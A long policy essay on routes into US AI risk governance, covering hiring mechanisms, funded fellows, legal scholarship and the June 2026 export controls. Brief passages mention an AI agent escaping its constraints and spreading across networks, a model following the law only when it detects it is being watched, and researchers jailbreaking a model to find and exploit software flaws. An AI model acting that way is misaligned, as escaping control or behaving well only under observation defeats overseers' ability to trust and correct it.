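Headhunting has the clearest results so far. 80,000 Hours uses AI to search a database of more than 16,000 candidates, and a person then refines the list. De Santis reports in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* that the service has helped to place more than 40 people since 2025, and that it ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one recent quarter. That is few placements for so many searches, though some of the recent searches may still succeed. De Santis doesn't report how many of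 the people placed were senior or came from government. About half of the people eventually hired for these jobs had never been in the database, so 80,000 Hours is recruiting someone to expand it. Former officials are probably among those missing, since few would think to register with an AI careers service.

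## How outside experts are placed in government, and who pays them

US agencies can legally take on outside experts in several ways. The choice determines who pays the salary, how soon the work can start and whether the expert may keep an outside job. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Institute for Law & AI and the research fellowship programme Cambridge ERA, describes the quicker methods in detail.

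### The legal routes

| Route | Employer | Who pays | How long | Federal ethics rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary civil service job | Agency | Agency | Open-ended | Apply in full |
| Schedule A job | Agency | Agency | Depends on the category | Apply in full |
| Political appointment | Agency or White House | Government | Until the administration ends it | Apply in full |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | Home institution, sometimes also the agency | Either or both | 2 years, extendable to 4 | Mostly apply |
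| Expert or consultant | Agency | Agency, or the outside employer if the expert waives government pay | Up to 2 years, or longer if part-time or occasional | Apply, more lightly with special status |
| Contract | Contractor | Contractor, out of agency fees | Length of the contract | Mostly don't apply |
| Congressional fellowship | Sponsor | Sponsor | Usually 1 year, may renew | House or Senate rules apply instead |

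Agency staff direct the work of experts placed through the first five routes. A contractor supervises its own people, while the agency sets the task. In Congress, the staff of the member or committee direct the fellow.

Suppose the Commerce Department wants to hire a lawyer who spent fifteen years on export controls and now works at a nonprofit think tank. For an ordinary job, it has to let the public apply and then rank the applicants, which takes about 100 days, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. Schedule A lets an agency skip this competition for categories of job approved by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency. Attorneys are one category, so the department can hire this lawyer directly. Other categories cover university faculty for up to 130 working days a year, fellowships of up to four years, and any "critical hiring need"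 for 30 days, which can be extended once for another 30. OPM can add categories without asking Congress.

The department could also make her a political appointee, if the administration approves and the job involves working closely with the department's leaders. She might then start sooner, because some political appointees have received security clearances in weeks or even days, while other recruits wait months.

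The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets a think tank employee work temporarily in a federal department while keeping her job. She must have worked at the think tank for at least 90 days, and the department must certify the think tank as an eligible nonprofit. The two organizations then sign an agreement on her duties, the length of the assignment and how they split the cost. The department can pay all, some or none of the cost, and a foundation can fund the think tank's share. She may lead a project but not write a civil servant's annual review. Either organization can end the assignment at any time, and it ends automatically if she leaves the think tank. Arranging an assignment usually takes three to six months.

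An agency can't bring in a policy adviser from an AI company under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), which excludes for-profit employers, but it can hire him as an expert or consultant. He may not do work that the agency's regular employees do, so he could advise on a new chip rule but not help clear a backlog of export licence applications. The agency can pay him at most about $163,000 a year (the 2025 rate), or he can waive government pay and keep his company salary.

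An agency can also designate an outside expert as a special government employee if it expects him to work no more than 130 days in the next 365. Eric Schmidt had this status at the National Security Commission on AI. The expert can keep drawing his company salary, even on days when the government pays him. But like every federal employee, he commits a crime if he takes part in a particular matter that would directly affect his own finances or his company's. He can help trace a cyberattack, for example, but he can't help decide whether to penalise his employer for it. Some restrictions still apply after he leaves government.

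An agency that uses a contract is buying a service, so the conflict-of-interest rules for employees mostly don't apply to the people who supply it. Setting up a standing contract with several firms takes months, but the agency can then order work within weeks.

Congressional offices get many of their outside experts through fellowships such as Horizon's. Press reports say the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) allows nonprofits to pay these fellows. But the study describes the act as covering assignments to federal agencies, so Senate rules probably govern fellows in a senator's office.

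### Why these routes are too slow for a crisis

The study concerns technical experts whom the government would need within days or weeks. It describes seven crises that could happen within two to five years, such as an AI agent that escapes its constraints and spreads across networks. It sorts the necessary expertise into eight types and draws on interviews with people in government, industry, universities and nonprofits about where the experts work. It then compares the faster hiring routes by whom an agency can hire, how, how quickly, who pays them, what work they can do and what conflicts of interest they might have. It considers only US citizens.

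The Institute for Law & AI and its partners found that even the faster routes into government routinely take three to six months. A lower-level Secret clearance alone typically takes several months. Experts from AI companies often own shares that create conflicts of interest, and few people would sell them for a few weeks of public service. Many hiring managers can't judge technical candidates. Employers may also refuse to lend their experts during a crisis, when those experts are most valuable, and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets a university end an assignment at any time.

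Much of the delay comes from practice, not law. The study itself says that an agency could conceivably use the "critical hiring need" category within days. Agencies can issue interim clearances, but they do so unevenly. This is why most of its six recommendations ask the government to do the slow work before a crisis:

1. List the AI security experts whom agencies already employ, with their skills and clearances.
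2. Create a national AI reserve corps.
3. Use contracts more, with some experts on retainer.
4. Create a hiring route for AI security experts, or open the IPA to companies.
5. Speed up clearances and apply more consistent standards to past drug use.
6. Employ and train recruiters who understand the technical work.

The authors think only the reserve corps might be enough by itself. The government would vet and clear its members in advance and call them up for short periods as special government employees. Members would train together and have pay and job protection similar to military reservists'.

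The findings on hiring times also apply to policy veterans, and so do the findings on clearances, unless the veteran still holds a clearance. Other barriers are lower for them because many work at nonprofits that can use the IPA, few own shares in AI companies, and a $163,000 salary is more attractive to a former diplomat than to an engineer who could earn several times as much.

The study's main premise applies less well to national security, legal and policy professionals. The study argues for a surge because most people who understand frontier models work outside government, but the government already employs thousands of diplomats, officers and lawyers whom it could reassign in an emergency. The case for putting veterans on standby is therefore strongest for rare specialists, such as someone who has designed inspections and also knows how data centres work.

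### Tech Force and the Strategic Reserve

OPM's Tech Force has since tested how quickly agencies can hire large numbers of people under Schedule A. The programme launched in December 2025 to bring in about 1,000 technologists for terms of up to two years, and the first round of applications closed on 2 February. OPM recruits and assesses candidates, but each agency hires them, pays them and arranges their clearances. By May agencies had hired roughly 200 people, 10 of whom had started work. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that about 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November.

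Reaching half the target in under a year is respectable for the federal government, and twice what the Biden administration's AI hiring drive managed in its first year. But only ten people were at work three months after the deadline, which supports the study's claim that a quick legal route doesn't guarantee quick hiring. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained of lengthy onboarding. Another official, Pete Waterman, wrote in a post that the legal preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult for the programme, and his agency temporarily put him on leave afterwards.

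Tech Force will do little for former diplomats and officers, because it is recruiting people early in their careers and experienced engineering managers, who will come mostly from about thirty partner companies. OPM also wants early-career workers to make up at least 33% of agencies' outside hires (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*), because only 7% of federal staff are under thirty. The Pentagon started its own branch, War Force, in June (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*), and OPM's director, Scott Kupor, plans more tracks for particular departments (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). A House bill would give fellows a faster path to permanent federal jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

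The government has also taken up the idea of a reserve. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, gave OPM 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people from outside government, who would help with AI security problems as needed. The deadline passed by the end of October at the latest, but OPM only had to start work by then. It does not appear to have announced any members, budget or terms of service. Until it does, the reserve is best thought of as a plan, although the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the memorandum as "establishing" it.

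The memorandum's wording may allow policy veterans into the reserve. One paragraph tells agencies to hire "technical AI talent", but the next, on the reserve, says only "AI talent", which could include an arms-control lawyer who knows AI. OPM will decide who qualifies when it writes the rules, so the obvious time for organisations to ask for such people to be included is before then.

### The dispute over privately funded fellows

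Allowing nonprofits to pay people who work in government saves public money, but it invites the suspicion that those people serve whoever pays them. Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) described the fellows and think tanks that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding. More than a dozen AI fellows worked in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had one who came straight from OpenAI.

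RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring to spend on AI and biosecurity research at his discretion. In April, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed outside contacts a detailed licensing proposal, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet.

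Critics inferred that the money was distorting policy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would protect the biggest AI companies from competition. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest, because the funder, Open Philanthropy, had ties to those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy employee, sat on Anthropic's board. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of Congress's ethics office, thought that paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide these ties.

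Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. It also said that its OpenAI grant was not an investment, that Muehlhauser had no financial stake in Anthropic, and that licensing would burden the leading companies most. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy. RAND said its rules stopped funders from influencing its findings, and that Alstott's draft was confidential because it wasn't final.

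The evidence mostly supports Horizon's account of who chose the placements. Fellows approach offices, and the offices decide whom to take. But Horizon chooses the fellows, and its donors choose to pay for experts on AI and biotechnology rather than, say, housing. A senator with a small budget may well accept a free AI specialist and then do more work on AI. Applicants also select themselves. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2022 that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it also valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Funders can influence policy in these ways without instructing fellows.

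It is harder to check who directed the work, because the offices have good reason to say that they did. Heinrich's office said that senior aides always supervised its fellow, and the House Science Committee gave a similar answer. Young's office said that its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing, and Rounds's did not respond. None of this shows that a funder directed a fellow's work. A better test of influence would compare how offices' AI bills and letters changed after a fellow arrived with how they changed in similar offices that never had one.

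The charge of secrecy is partly right. Lazzaro (2023) went too far in *Fortune* by summarising Politico's findings as an organisation "covertly wielding influence". Politico found many of the placements, and the Blumenthal fellow's previous job at OpenAI, on Horizon's own website, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy described the first funder's link to OpenAI when Horizon was a year old. However, Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner later supplied part of the answer, reporting that Good Ventures, another foundation run by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant.

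The financial conflict is real but indirect. Moskovitz's promise removes his personal gain, but he still has an interest in Anthropic's success because he has more to give away if its value rises. Federal conflict rules would not cover this, since they apply to the interests of an official and the official's outside employer, not those of the employer's donors. The two companies disagreed about licensing, however. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it looked like "picking winners". Fellows who helped draft a licensing bill would therefore have been supporting OpenAI's stated position against Anthropic's.

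The Examiner's 2025 article shifted the argument to chip export controls, which many effective altruists support. Two of Horizon's published profiles describe fellows who worked on these controls, one at a House committee and the other at the bureau that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, but his office would not say whether the fellow had helped. An office already worried about chips would want a fellow who understands them, so the overlap is weak evidence that the fellow influenced the bill. Many national security hawks with no link to effective altruism also support the controls. The article repeats Stretton's 2023 criticism word for word, so it adds no new judgement on the ethics. By then Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican offices in Congress and six with Democratic ones, which is good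 evidence against partisan bias but doesn't answer the complaint about its choice of subjects.

The evidence of influence is clearer for RAND than for any fellow. According to the Examiner, Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming executive action. Governments consult think tanks to inform policy, so there is nothing improper in this if officials know who paid for the analysis. Circulating a proposal to 40 staffers without putting it online is harder to defend, even if it is a draft, because opponents can't answer an argument they haven't seen.

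These questions will matter more as placements become more senior, because a senior fellow may advise a cabinet secretary directly, while a junior fellow in the Senate has several people above them who can reject a bad draft. The simplest safeguard would be for the host to publish who funds each fellow, what the fellow works on, and which decisions the fellow must stay out of.

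## How lawyers and legal scholars enter AI risk governance

Because US agencies can hire attorneys directly, lawyers have an easier route into government than most outside experts. But much of the legal work on AI risk takes place in universities, law firms and nonprofits. There are at least six kinds:

| Work | A question it might answer |
|---|---|
| Reading existing statutes | Can the Commerce Department already order a company to withdraw a model? |
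| Drafting bills and treaties | How should a bill define "frontier model" so that the definition still works in three years? |
| Designing liability and insurance | Who pays if a model helps someone attack a hospital, and can they afford it? |
| Litigation | Which of an AI company's customers has suffered the kind of harm that lets it sue the government? |
| Advising evaluators and whistleblowers | Can an employee show a regulator a test result that the company marked confidential? |
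| Binding AI agents by law | Should an AI agent refuse an illegal order from the official it works for? |

### What different lawyers contribute

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government 11 days later. One of Legion's lawyers had previously managed compliance inside a large federal contractor, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A practising lawyer like her knows how to turn a client's lost access into a claim that a court might hear. She also has to understand that a subscriber receives a model's replies but not the model itself, because the legality of the order depends partly on that difference.

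Former government counsel know which powers an agency is likely to use. Alan Rozenshtein worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division and now teaches law at the University of Minnesota. Three days after the order, while its text was still secret, Rozenshtein (2026) correctly identified it in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* as an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* also identified the kind of letter, but wrongly expected it to rest on Commerce's power over weapons of mass destruction. Former counsel usually have to learn how to judge a safety test, which mattered here because the government's case concerned a single jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards.

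Law professors can spend years on an idea before anyone needs it. But they risk designing rules for machines that nobody can build, so they have to learn what engineers can train a model to do and how to check whether the model does it.

### From the Legal Priorities Project to LawAI

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) began as the Legal Priorities Project, which set out to find the most useful legal research on any subject. EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* traces the idea to an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in 2018. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* dates its start to 2019, when Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met at the school. They launched the project with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund, and studied subjects including pandemic preparedness and the design of institutions. They came to think that AI was the most important legal challenge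 of the time, so they dropped their other subjects and changed the name.

LawAI now has a team for US law, another for EU law and a third, Legal Frontiers, for longer-term ideas. In *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, a podcast about one of LawAI's recent papers, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discuss why governments should build up their capacity to deal with transformative AI before they know what it will be able to do.

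O'Keefe, LawAI's research director, previously led a policy team at OpenAI, and LawAI's director of US policy clerked for a federal appeals court. From these backgrounds, LawAI's leaders seem to have risen with the field rather than been recruited from established careers. People with established careers have more often joined as affiliates. Rozenshtein is a visiting senior fellow. So is Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, who also advises the Center for AI Safety, edits for *Lawfare*, holds a visiting position at Forethought and co-directs the Center for Law & AI Risk, according to LawAI's *Prof Peter N. Salib*. Because a few people work with several of these organisations, two that agree may have consulted the same professor.

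Legal academics had some reason to fear that their profession would ignore AI safety. Salib and two other law professors, Yonathan Arbel and Kevin Frazier, sought money for a symposium on the subject in a leading law review. Their request on a charitable funding site, Manifund's *Funding a consortium of legal scholars and academics doing AI safety*, lists a lack of interest from top reviews as the main way the plan could fail. In that case, they might have spent the money on a prize competition instead. Interest has since grown. In September 2025, Arbel and Salib gave a lunchtime talk on catastrophic AI risk at Harvard. Harvard Law School's *Law for Large-Scale AI Risk* (2025) advertised the talk as requiring no technical background and leaving time for questions about careers.

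### Fellowships and later careers

The shortest way to try the field is to attend an event such as LawAI's *Summer Institute on Law and AI 2026*, which ran from the evening of 15 July to the morning of 18 July and was open to students, professionals and academics. LawAI's *2026 Summer Research Fellowship* lasted ten weeks and paid $1,500 to $2,400 a week, depending partly on seniority. At the top rate, a fellow earned $24,000, as much as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy pays its senior fellows for three months. A lawyer on sabbatical could take the ten weeks, but a partner in a firm would probably have to explain the absence to clients.

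LawAI's new Law & AI Academic Fellowship is for people who plan to become law professors in the United States. It lasts two years, with a possible third, and pays $130,000 a year. LawAI looks for strong law school results and experience such as a clerkship, private practice, public service or published research. Fellows don't have to teach, and an academic mentor helps them prepare for the job market. LawAI lists 24 areas of interest, including tax and labour law, so a specialist in almost any field could propose a project. It also asks whether an applicant's research is suited to changes at least as profound as those of the Industrial Revolution. A tax lawyer would probably not meet that criterion with a project on how to depreciate graphics chips, but would have a better chance with one on how governments could raise revenue if AI did most of the work.

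Fellows may publish without LawAI's approval and may criticise LawAI and its funders. These terms address some of the complaints about privately funded fellows in Congress, though LawAI says that employees who have donated to it may influence hiring.

LawAI says former research fellows have gone to the US Department of Commerce, the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute, AI companies, universities and think tanks. It gives no numbers and doesn't distinguish students from people who had already practised law for a decade. The academic fellowship has no track record yet, because its first applications closed in July 2026.

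### Making companies pay for catastrophic risk

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, came to AI from climate policy. He had worked for the Climate Leadership Council and the White House Council on Environmental Quality, according to Center for AI Policy's *Gabriel Weil*, and has a master's degree in environmental law. Pollution is the standard example of a company profiting from an activity while others bear part of the cost. Weil sees catastrophic AI risk the same way, and wants tort law, the law of compensation for harm, to make developers bear that cost.

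Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. This works badly if nobody knows how to make a frontier model safe, because a company could take every known precaution, still impose a large risk, and owe nothing. Weil therefore favours strict liability, under which the company pays for the harm whether or not it was careful. American courts already apply that rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting.

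A catastrophe raises a harder problem. A company that caused a trillion dollars of damage would go bankrupt long before it had paid, and after an extinction there would be no court. Weil's answer is to charge for the large risk when a smaller accident of the same kind happens. The extra payment, called punitive damages, would be:

extra damages = expected harm too large to compensate / probability of the smaller accident

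Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10 million chance of a catastrophe that a court values at $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 million. If the release also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident from the same fault, the court would add $100 million to the damages for that accident. Before release, the company would then expect to pay $1 million for the larger risk, so it has a reason to spend up to that much on removing the risk. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at stake examines the model first.

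The extra damages depend on the estimate of 1 in 10 million. If a jury believed an expert who put the chance at 1 in a million, they would be $1 billion, and nobody has the data to show which expert is right. Existing law is another obstacle. If the smaller accident did $2 million of damage, extra damages of $100 million would be 50 times as much, and the US Supreme Court has said that ratios above single digits will rarely be constitutional. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct, so legislatures would probably have to change the rules. Insurers might also refuse to cover a risk they can't price, in which case requiring insurance would effectively ban the activity.

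The main weakness of liability is that it depends on small accidents happening first. The hacking incidents of 2026 suggest that some do, but a victim with minor losses may not bother to sue. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would give no one grounds to sue before then. Liability therefore seems more useful for misuse and ordinary failures than for the most extreme kinds of loss of control, where rules that apply before release matter more.

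Tort professors can join this debate with the knowledge they already have, which probably helps explain why it has attracted legal scholars. They need to learn the technical material later, when they have to judge whether a small accident and a possible catastrophe share a cause.

### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

If an official tells a clerk to search a political opponent's tax records, the clerk may refuse, resign or testify later, partly from conscience and partly from fear of prison. An AI agent would have neither motive unless someone designed it to behave as though it did. O'Keefe and his colleagues want developers to build agents that refuse such orders. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) adds that agents should also refuse to use illegal means for lawful tasks, such as hacking a competitor to win a contract. The proposal includes making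 this design compulsory in some settings, most obviously government.

Law-following AI is one answer to the argument that AI could let a small group seize power, since such a group would need AI systems that would break the law. It also appeals to lawyers because developers would build AI to follow laws that legislatures and courts have worked out over centuries, rather than a moral code chosen by companies. O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that the law could impose duties on AI agents without granting them rights. An article setting out the idea was due to appear in the *Fordham Law Review*, according to LawAI's *Workshop on Law-Following AI*. The workshop brought more than forty scholars from law, computer science and related fields to Cambridge in August 2025.

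One objection to requiring AI agents to obey the law is that competent lawyers often disagree about what the law is. An agent would be useless if it refused everything doubtful, but it would help with a great deal of harm if it refused only flagrant crimes. Another objection is that laws can be bad. A government that controls the legislature can legalize a purge before carrying it out, and an agent that obeys the law in a dictatorship would enforce the dictator's laws. The rule would therefore do more to protect existing democracies than to help people who don't live in one.

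The technical objection may be the most serious. Training an agent to follow the law reliably is part of the general problem of making AI do what people intend, and a model that can detect a test may follow the law only when it is being watched. A legal duty wouldn't solve this problem, but with one in place evaluators would know what to test for. Computer scientists at such a workshop can also tell law professors early if a proposed duty is impossible to check.

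### The June 2026 export controls

A Commerce Department letter about two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the result a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

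**Authority.** The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an export might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Both assume that an export takes place, and whether it does depends on what the government is trying to control. Rozenshtein separates three possible targets:

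| Target | Does export law reach it? | What a control would do |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Most clearly | Restrict foreign employees who handle them, but not ordinary users |
| Dangerous outputs | Arguably, if they contain information needed to build or use a controlled item | Block some answers, if filters work |
| All access to the running model | Doubtful | Cut off every foreign user |

The letter focused on access. Under three official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, using software over the internet is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had the power to control it.

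Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model by distillation, which means sending it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws a close parallel with ordinary software. Export rules treat showing a foreigner source code, which programmers write, as an export, but exclude object code, which computers run, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from one to the other. It argues that distillation should get the same treatment. That is a good legal argument, but it weakens if distillation has become much cheaper and more complete than reconstructing source code, which is an engineering question that a lawyer can't answer from the regulations.

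A rule about military intelligence in a few countries became a ban on every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom may have been the people best able to fix the jailbreak. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban also locked out people who defend networks in allied countries. A lawyer would look for a narrower order, such as one limited to users in China, but would need an engineer to say whether Anthropic could enforce it, since users can disguise their location.

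Anthropic's testing found that two less capable models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, could reproduce the results. Under the regulation, the test is whether there is an unacceptable risk of diversion, and a court could find that risk in several models at once. An engineer may still think the finding settles the argument, because the ban left the same capabilities available in other models. The finding is more useful for showing that Commerce treated one company unfairly.

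An agency normally has to give notice of a new rule, consider comments and defend its reasons in court. U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts export controls from most of these requirements, including the usual route to judicial review. A judge might therefore never consider the engineer's best evidence under the usual test of whether an agency acted arbitrarily. A company would instead have to argue, for example, that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution.

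Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision either and that these letters don't require interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had assessed the risk itself, and pointed to its AI testing centre. But the emerging-technology ground may carry stricter duties. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process attached to that ground. Their 12 questions also cover the tests behind the decision, who ran them, and whether other models had the same abilities. Writing those questions, or noticing an evasive reply to them, would take a lawyer and an evaluator working together.

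**Speech.** The First Amendment restricts government control of information, and export law partly reflects this by exempting software that is already widely available. Legion argued that Fable and its outputs were informational materials, which a related sanctions law protects. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The government may have even less room to regulate open models. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left only a narrow path for doing so. Here too, courts first need a technical description, since judges could disagree about whether a file of numbers is more like a publication or a machine part.

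No court answered any of these questions about the June letter. Commerce let some trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Legion then dropped its case. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the jailbreak more than 99% of the time, and promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back but set no criteria for doing so.

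The closest later rulings concern the Pentagon's separate decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim" and found the designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, which is again partly a claim about how the technology works. The two rulings suggest that a constitutional challenge can succeed even on national security matters, but that a company can't count on it.

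The episode also changed what companies do voluntarily. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now effectively licenses frontier models, although the president's June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Adam Conner, who wrote it, accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require disclosure, provide access to the courts and perhaps give itself a veto. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The think tank is a consistent critic of the administration,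 but this complaint about secrecy doesn't depend on its politics. Whoever drafts the statute Conner wants will need to decide whether "release" covers a reply to a prompt.

### The pull of compliance work

Some people in AI risk policy worry that lawyers will produce paperwork without making anyone safer. Spencer Fane's advice to companies after the June episode shows why. It covers contract clauses on government action, suspended services, backup suppliers, who pays for new controls, and what AI vendors must disclose. This helps a business that lost access to its model for 18 days, but it doesn't address whether the model was dangerous. Law schools train people for the same market. UC Law San Francisco's *LexLab Program Prepares Lawyers for the Frontlines of AI Policy and Practice* (2026) describes a week-long course on privacy, product liability, intellectual property, compliance and risk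 management.

Yet the June dispute was about what counts as a "release", and a lawyer who had defined the term in advance would have done more to control dangerous models than most essays about superintelligence. Legal detail distracts when nobody asks what harm it prevents. If a rule only requires a company to "test" each model, the company can comply by running a weak test. A careful lawyer would specify who runs the test, how much computing power they may use and what happens if the model fails, and would need an evaluator's help with all three.

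Pay is a strong reason for lawyers to choose corporate practice over AI risk work. In 2025 large New York law firms paid new graduates $225,000 a year, and experienced lawyers at those firms earn much more, while LawAI offers its academic fellows $130,000. Nobody seems to have counted how many lawyers leave AI risk work for corporate practice or turn it down. Some of those who join AI companies will still work on risk. Anthropic, for example, needs someone to make sure it keeps its promises to the Commerce Department. A lawyer who does that for five years will also know which safety rules engineers follow and which they work around, and may be a better recruit for a regulator than one who went straight to a think tank.

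## What the law lets former officials do in AI

US law usually lets officials join an AI company, or any other employer, as soon as they leave government. It limits which government offices they may contact on the new employer's behalf, but seldom stops them from advising that employer in private. An organisation that hires a former official may therefore have to wait a year or more to use their government contacts, but it can draw on most of their knowledge immediately.

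### The main statute

The most important rules are in section 207 of the federal criminal code, *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*. A wilful violation is punishable by up to five years in prison.

| Who | What they may not do | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who worked in the executive branch | Represent someone else to an agency or court on a matter they handled personally | Permanently |
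| Anyone who supervised such work | Do the same on a matter that was pending under them in their last year | 2 years |
| Senior officials | Ask their former agency, for someone else, to act on any matter | 1 year |
| Very senior officials, such as cabinet secretaries | Ask the same of their former agency, or of top appointees anywhere in the executive branch | 2 years |
| Senior and very senior officials | Represent or advise a foreign government or party in order to influence a US decision | 1 year |
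| Anyone who took part in certain trade or treaty talks in their last year | Use protected information from the talks to represent or advise someone else about them | 1 year |

The bans on particular matters cover only matters that involved specific parties at the time, such as a contract, an investigation or one company's licence application. They don't cover a general rule on chip exports, so once any cooling-off period has passed, the official who wrote the rule can represent a company that wants it changed. This is a large gap for AI governance, where the most valuable decisions are often general rules.

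Whether an official counts as "senior" depends mainly on pay. The threshold was a basic salary of about $195,000 in 2025, but generals and admirals count as senior regardless of pay. The one-year ban doesn't apply to occasional advisers who served as special government employees for fewer than 60 days in their final year. An official on loan to another agency counts as an employee of both, so a Commerce official who spends her last year at the Pentagon may be subject to the ban at both departments.

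The limit on treaty talks covers only agreements that need the Senate's consent. If the United States and China limited training runs through an executive agreement instead, this clause wouldn't stop a former American negotiator from privately advising a think tank about the next round of talks. Secrecy rules would still bar advice that drew on classified information.

Section 207 also has exceptions that suit AI work unusually well. A former official may give an agency purely scientific or technical information under procedures the agency accepts. This might cover a safety researcher who reports how a model behaved in a test, but it wouldn't cover urging the agency to restrict the model. Former officials may also testify under oath. And the bans on contacting the executive branch don't extend to Congress, so a former White House adviser can lobby senators about AI as soon as they leave government,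 unless the client is a foreign government.

Congressional staff have a one-year cooling-off period if they earned at least 75% of a member's salary, or $130,500 at the 2025 rate. During that year, a former Senate aide may not lobby anyone in the Senate. A former aide to a House member is barred only from lobbying that member and the member's staff, and can lobby the other 434 offices immediately. A think tank choosing between two equally good staffers above the salary threshold would therefore get more early meetings by hiring the one from the House.

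### Rules that start before the last day

Officials face restrictions as soon as they start looking for a job. Under section 208 of the same code, an official negotiating with a possible employer must stay out of any particular matter that would directly affect that employer's finances. This covers more than section 207's permanent ban, because it can include a general rule that concerns a small, identifiable group of companies. An official discussing a job with Anthropic would probably have to withdraw from work on a rule that applied only to developers of frontier models. If that official handles little else, a few months of negotiation could leave them with hardly any work.

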